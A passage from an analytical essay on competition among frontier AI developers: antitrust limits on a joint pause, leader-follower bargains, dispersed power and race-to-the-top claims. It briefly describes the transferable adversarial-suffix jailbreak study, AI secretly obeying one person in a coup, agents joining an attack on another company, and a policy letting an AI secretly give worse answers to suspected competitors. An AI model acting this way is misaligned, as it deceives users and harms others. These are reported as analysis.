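An agreement between three leading companies would be the easiest to check, but it raises antitrust concerns. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as deals to fix prices or divide up a market, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A joint pause by AI developers could look like an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the things antitrust law was meant to prevent. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, calls it a hard case, although it might be the most useful safety measure available. A court might well approve a carefully designed pause, but the cost and publicity of an investigation can be enough to deter companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour,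 but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects that they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators.

In December 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission made the law less clear by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests several ways to fix this. The two agencies could issue new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. A group of developers could ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan, or Congress could model a new law on a 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law.

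Only the second of these would clearly cover a pause, and only for one plan at a time. For a general solution, Felstead suggests extending a law on joint research. The law requires courts to weigh the benefits of such projects and limits the damages companies may have to pay, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability in a model, as long as they were temporary and open to review.

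The law is less of an obstacle to sharing warnings. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses the Frontier Model Forum as a way for companies to cooperate through an intermediary, though the Forum does not replace direct agreements between them. The Sherman Act's ban on agreements also does not stop a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic did.

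Competition law also gives newcomers some protection. Three dominant companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or to write standards that only they can afford to meet, and Mistral or Thinking Machines Lab would have good reason to complain. The simplest way to avoid this is for a government to set the same limit for everyone. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons, and "Pacing the Frontier" also appeals to the government instead of asking its signatories' employers to make a private deal.

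### Sharing discoveries to keep rivals out

If followers can spoil an agreement, the leader could offer them something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the research organisation GovAI, models such a bargain between two countries. Both build up knowledge through research over many periods. Each discovery brings its owner some benefit, but some turn out to harm both countries. The first to reach transformative AI gains a great deal, and the other loses.

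In the bargain, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The follower gets useful knowledge without paying for the research and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader no longer has a competitor close behind, so it can take more time before using risky technology.

Money would not work as well as shared discoveries. If the leader paid the follower in one sum, the follower could take the money and go on racing. If it paid in instalments, the follower would fall further behind each year until it was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word. The bargain can survive even when neither side can see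 everything the other does.

Stafford and Trager find that when coming first is very valuable, a bargain between a leader and a follower may be possible only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one that is far behind cannot force the leader to offer it anything. By that reasoning, Moonshot is a more plausible partner than Mistral, while OpenAI and Anthropic are too close for either to accept an offer to stay out.

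Their main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. American protection of allies and other factors also helped keep that number low. Critics worry that the civilian help has sometimes spread knowledge useful for weapons.

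AI developers would find this bargain harder to make. The leader has to offer something the follower cannot get otherwise, but followers already learn a lot from open weights, published research and distillation without promising anything in return. Competition law would also be an obstacle for private companies, because a promise not to compete in exchange for technology could look like dividing up a market. Governments could make the exchange more easily.

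In a crowded field, unlike in a model with two countries, the leader would have to make a deal with every follower close enough to be dangerous, and each deal would give more developers access to its discoveries. Generous terms would also give founders and investors a new reason to build a company that could threaten the leader, because they could expect a reward for stopping.

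## What is gained by having more developers?

The main gain from a larger field is protection against one company or government controlling a powerful technology. A larger field also gives users alternatives and has more people looking for faults and trying different methods. Most of these benefits come from the first few developers that are independent of one another, so going from one developer to three helps much more than going from ten to twelve. It is harder to tell whether a company founded to be safer than its rivals makes the whole field safer.

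### Dividing power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes how control of AI could become political power. Unlike a car factory, a general-purpose model can do mental work in every industry, and its owner can sell it anywhere in the world. If customers had no substitute, the owner could ruin a company by cutting off its access, or disrupt a whole country much as a national strike would. Governments that wanted growth and feared foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and later make them part of the security state.

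Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with terrible consequences, and considers competition policy a critical tool against it. The danger depends on how easily others can catch up with the leaders. So far, they have usually caught up within months.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more direct route to power. People seizing a country have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that replaced them would remove this obstacle, especially if it secretly obeyed one person, or if only a small group could use the strongest models. When several developers have models of similar strength, the others might detect or resist a plot at one of them.

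This protection works only against dangers that a defender with equally good AI can stop. It may work against a coup or a cyberattack. It does little against an engineered disease, because one attacker could cause enormous harm however many other people had the same model. Each additional developer is also another possible source of such a model.

The number of companies also overstates how widely power is divided among them. Most of them depend on Nvidia and on the same Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and many are subject to the same government. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. A customer who switched from one company to the other would still have depended on that government's decisions. Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek, in China, may therefore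 add more independence than another Californian start-up would, even one with a better model.

### One project or several?

The main alternative to a larger field is to merge the leading developers into one national project under government control. This would end the race between them and might protect their models better. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. Thieves need to succeed only once, so each extra developer near the frontier gives them another chance.

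Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares having one Western project with having several, looking at racing, security and concentrated power. A single project would stop Western companies racing one another, but might alarm China into racing harder. It could have better security, but would also attract more determined spies. Hadshar and Davidson found the overall effect on racing and security unclear, and tentatively opposed a merger because it would put so much power in one place.

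The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warns of dangers at both extremes. If the American government went ahead without a deal with China, its leaders could more easily claim strategic reasons for keeping the best models to themselves. But if it left companies without oversight, at least one would very probably rush into building a superintelligence that nobody could control. If both warnings are right, several developers are better than one only if somebody supervises them.

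### Leaving a bad provider

Users can punish a bad company by leaving it, which is easy to do with chatbots. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the novelist and technology critic Doctorow (2026) describes asking makers of AI gadgets at a trade fair what they would do if their supplier raised its prices. They all said they could switch to another chatbot with one click.

Complaints also carry more weight when users have alternatives. In June 2026 Anthropic was criticized for a policy that let its AI secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing model, and it soon reversed the policy (Konwinski, 2026, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

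Businesses that build their products on someone else's model have less freedom. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* gives the example of Windsurf, a programming tool that Anthropic cut off from Claude in mid-2025. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Because other developers existed, Windsurf could still offer its customers other models, but many customers had wanted Claude.

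Customers also need to know which provider is worse. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants governments to require AI companies to be more open so that customers and investors who care about safety can influence those companies.

Customers may even leave a company for being careful. When Anthropic and OpenAI talked about slowing down in September 2026, some start-ups that rely on their models were alarmed, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Easy switching rewards companies for offering whatever customers notice and want, including speed.

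### Finding faults and trying other methods

Konwinski also argues for a larger field on safety grounds, saying that "safety is error correction." Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Rival developers have the skill and the motive to do this to one another. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions.

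That exchange needed only two developers, though, and much of the best checking doesn't require a rival developer. METR, which does not build frontier models, worked out how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. For outside researchers, access to models matters more than the number of developers. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, complain that companies still decide which researchers get access, what they can study and how much they can publish. They propose independent research institutions that would work at the frontier and advise policymakers, with lasting support from governments, industry and philanthropists. Nearly everyone who understands frontier models well enough to advise a regulator now works for a company the regulator would oversee.

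More developers can also try more ideas. The newsletter A Letter a Day describes five Chinese laboratories and Mistral as running parallel research programmes, which differ because the developers have different data, chips and research traditions. Its main example is DeepSeek, which matched the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 with far less compute. AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes are pursuing more unusual approaches, and an incumbent that had already spent billions on language models would have had little reason to commit fully to either.

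But most newcomers use much the same methods as the leaders, so they can inherit the same flaws. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with strings of odd characters, found by searching for ones that made small open models ignore their safety training. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suspected that they worked so well on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Distillation had probably passed on a weakness along with the abilities, whereas Anthropic's different training seems to have helped Claude 2 resist the attack.

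A simple calculation shows how much shared methods matter. Suppose each developer's model has a 20% chance of a particular serious fault, and users are safe as long as at least one model lacks it. In the last column, half of each developer's 20% risk comes from a method they all use.

| Developers | Chance that every model has the fault, if faults are independent | If half the risk comes from a shared method |
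|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If developers all use the same method, the second one brings almost all the benefit, and adding more cannot reduce the risk below 10%. Adding one developer that uses a different method would do more good than adding ten that use the same one.

### Do calls to slow down protect the leaders?

Some people who want a larger field think the leading companies are using safety to prevent one. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that customers switch so easily that no company can recover the cost of an expensive model before a rival releases a better one. He says the companies would like to stop competing, but an agreement to do so would break antitrust law, and Chinese open models would take their customers. If they could persuade the government that superintelligence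 threatens everyone, it might permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models. Doctorow suggests that their warnings about superintelligence may serve this purpose.

He points out that large technology companies have colluded before, for example by secretly agreeing not to hire one another's engineers. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance similarly suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A year later, a new frontier model had led the administration to reconsider its dismissal of safety.

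Investors in start-ups also worry about regulation. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. In July 2026 Horowitz defended open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate AI (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *The Fight Over Open Source AI*). His firm has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, so it would lose money if new rules kept newcomers out.

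The charge is flawed because a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Thompson (2026) allows for this in *Frontier Overhangs*, writing that the leaders may sincerely want to slow down but would also gain strategically from the extra time. Doctorow's argument depends on treating superintelligence as hype about a "word-guessing program", which is hard to maintain after hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company.

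Not everyone's position matches their place in the race. Parekh reports that Musk, whose company was behind, supported Amodei's proposal to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed slowing down. Huang sells chips to nearly every developer, so he has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown.

Bueno de Mesquita gave UChicago Harris a third explanation, between public spirit and a plot to stop competing. Companies may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. The details of a proposal are a better guide to its effects than its supporters' motives. A speed limit on only the most capable models would slow the leaders most and let others catch up. A licence that costs every developer $50 million would hardly affect Google but could put a start-up out of business, and a ban on open weights would remove the leaders' cheapest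 competitors.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it, so careful people should be among those building it. Amodei says the company set out to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. A company at the frontier can test precautions on the strongest models, hire good safety researchers and speak to governments with authority. When rivals see that a precaution doesn't ruin its business, they have less excuse for omitting it.

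Other developers have followed Anthropic's example on safety to some extent. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and xAI in early 2025. But *Two Anthropics*, a sceptical essay on an investment blog, points out that large companies under similar pressure from regulators might have written similar policies anyway. It also argues that the more Anthropic competes with its rivals for customers, the less reason they have to copy it.

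The larger objection is that each company founded for safety added a rival. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic are now each other's closest rivals, which makes them the most likely to push each other into taking risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic could each have reduced the number of competitors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has not applied this to Anthropic. *Two Anthropics* reports that in November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger of the two companies, and that he declined both. The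 essay takes his refusal as a sign that he was sincere about safety. His refusal also kept the two companies as separate competitors, though a merged company might have ended up under the leaders whom Anthropic's founders had left.

In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strong if careful staff mainly make a company look responsible, or if their work also makes its models more capable. But more than 1,100 people inside these companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" that summer, and their signatures carried more weight than outsiders' would have. If all the safety-minded staff left, the people who stayed would also be less cautious on average. A researcher who left to raise a billion dollars for another neolab would probably add a competitor, while one who moved to METR would not.

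### Safe Superintelligence's plan

Sutskever's company tried to avoid this problem by staying out of the market. When he founded it in June 2024, he said that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then, a plan the company called a "straight shot". With no customers to satisfy or launches to rush, it could in theory wait until its work was safe, and its rivals would have no new product to respond to.

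Secrecy weakens the second advantage, because a nervous rival may assume that Safe Superintelligence is about to succeed. The plan also removes the main way a race to the top could work, since nobody can copy precautions they cannot see. Society would also face an extremely powerful system without first finding the faults in weaker versions.

Sutskever has come to accept part of this last objection. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people need to see what it can do. The August 2026 report of a possible first product suggests that the company may be changing course, which would expose it to the commercial pressure it was founded to escape.

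### What would show a net benefit?

A safety-minded company helps overall if its own care and the practices others copy from it remove more risk than it adds by making everyone hurry. *Two Anthropics* proposes testing whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities, and judges that they currently do not. Written safety policies have spread about as fast as capabilities. OpenAI took three months to follow Anthropic's framework and Google DeepMind took eight, while open models took five to nine months to match recent leading ones. But writing a policy is much easier than carrying it out, and several companies, including Anthropic, later dropped the pause commitments that had spread from Anthropic to others.

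Better evidence would be a rival adopting something expensive that it had not planned, soon after the safety-minded company did and before any law required it. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees is a good chance to look for this. If OpenAI and xAI voluntarily did the same, and the evaluators then caught dangerous faults before release, Anthropic could reasonably claim some credit. Internal messages, perhaps from a lawsuit, could show the opposite if rivals had shortened their testing because Anthropic was about to launch a model.

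A new developer may speed up the field by much more than it can slow it down by holding back alone. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If Anthropic's presence since 2021 has brought them forward by even one month, it would need about a dozen such delays to offset that. Its defenders would have to show that better safety research or regulation outweighed the lost time. That could well be true, but nobody has measured it.

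### A cautious public developer

A newcomer might make its rivals more careful just because it would be safer if it won. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome "in some environments", partly because private developers become more cautious in response.

The earlier example, in which a private company's AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100, shows how this could work. Winning was worth −12 to a company and losing to a private rival −20, so winning was better by 8. If a public project whose AGI has only a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe joins the race, losing to it is worth −2 to the company, which is better than winning. If the public project would win 10% of the races that the company loses, losing is worth −18.2 on average, and the company still has nearly as much reason to hurry. At 44%,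 the company gains nothing by coming first, and above that it would rather lose.

The public project therefore has to be able to compete with the leading developers. Safety work uses resources that could have gone to speed, so a cautious project needs more money and chips than its rivals to keep up. UChicago Harris notes that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in September 2025, but it was too far behind the leaders to change how they behave. Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons and accepts that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. It could still find faults and train independent experts, but it would not make developers in the race feel more threatened or more secure.

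Private companies also have to believe that the project is safer and will stay that way. A government that feared losing to China might order its researchers to hurry, and the project would then join the race with a larger budget. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports that in 2024 an American congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" AGI. Though public, such a program would be almost the opposite of the cautious developer in the model.

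It also matters where the project gets its staff and chips. If it hired safety researchers away from Anthropic and Google, those companies' models might become more dangerous while its own became safer. New funding to train researchers and build data centres would avoid this, but it would take several years.
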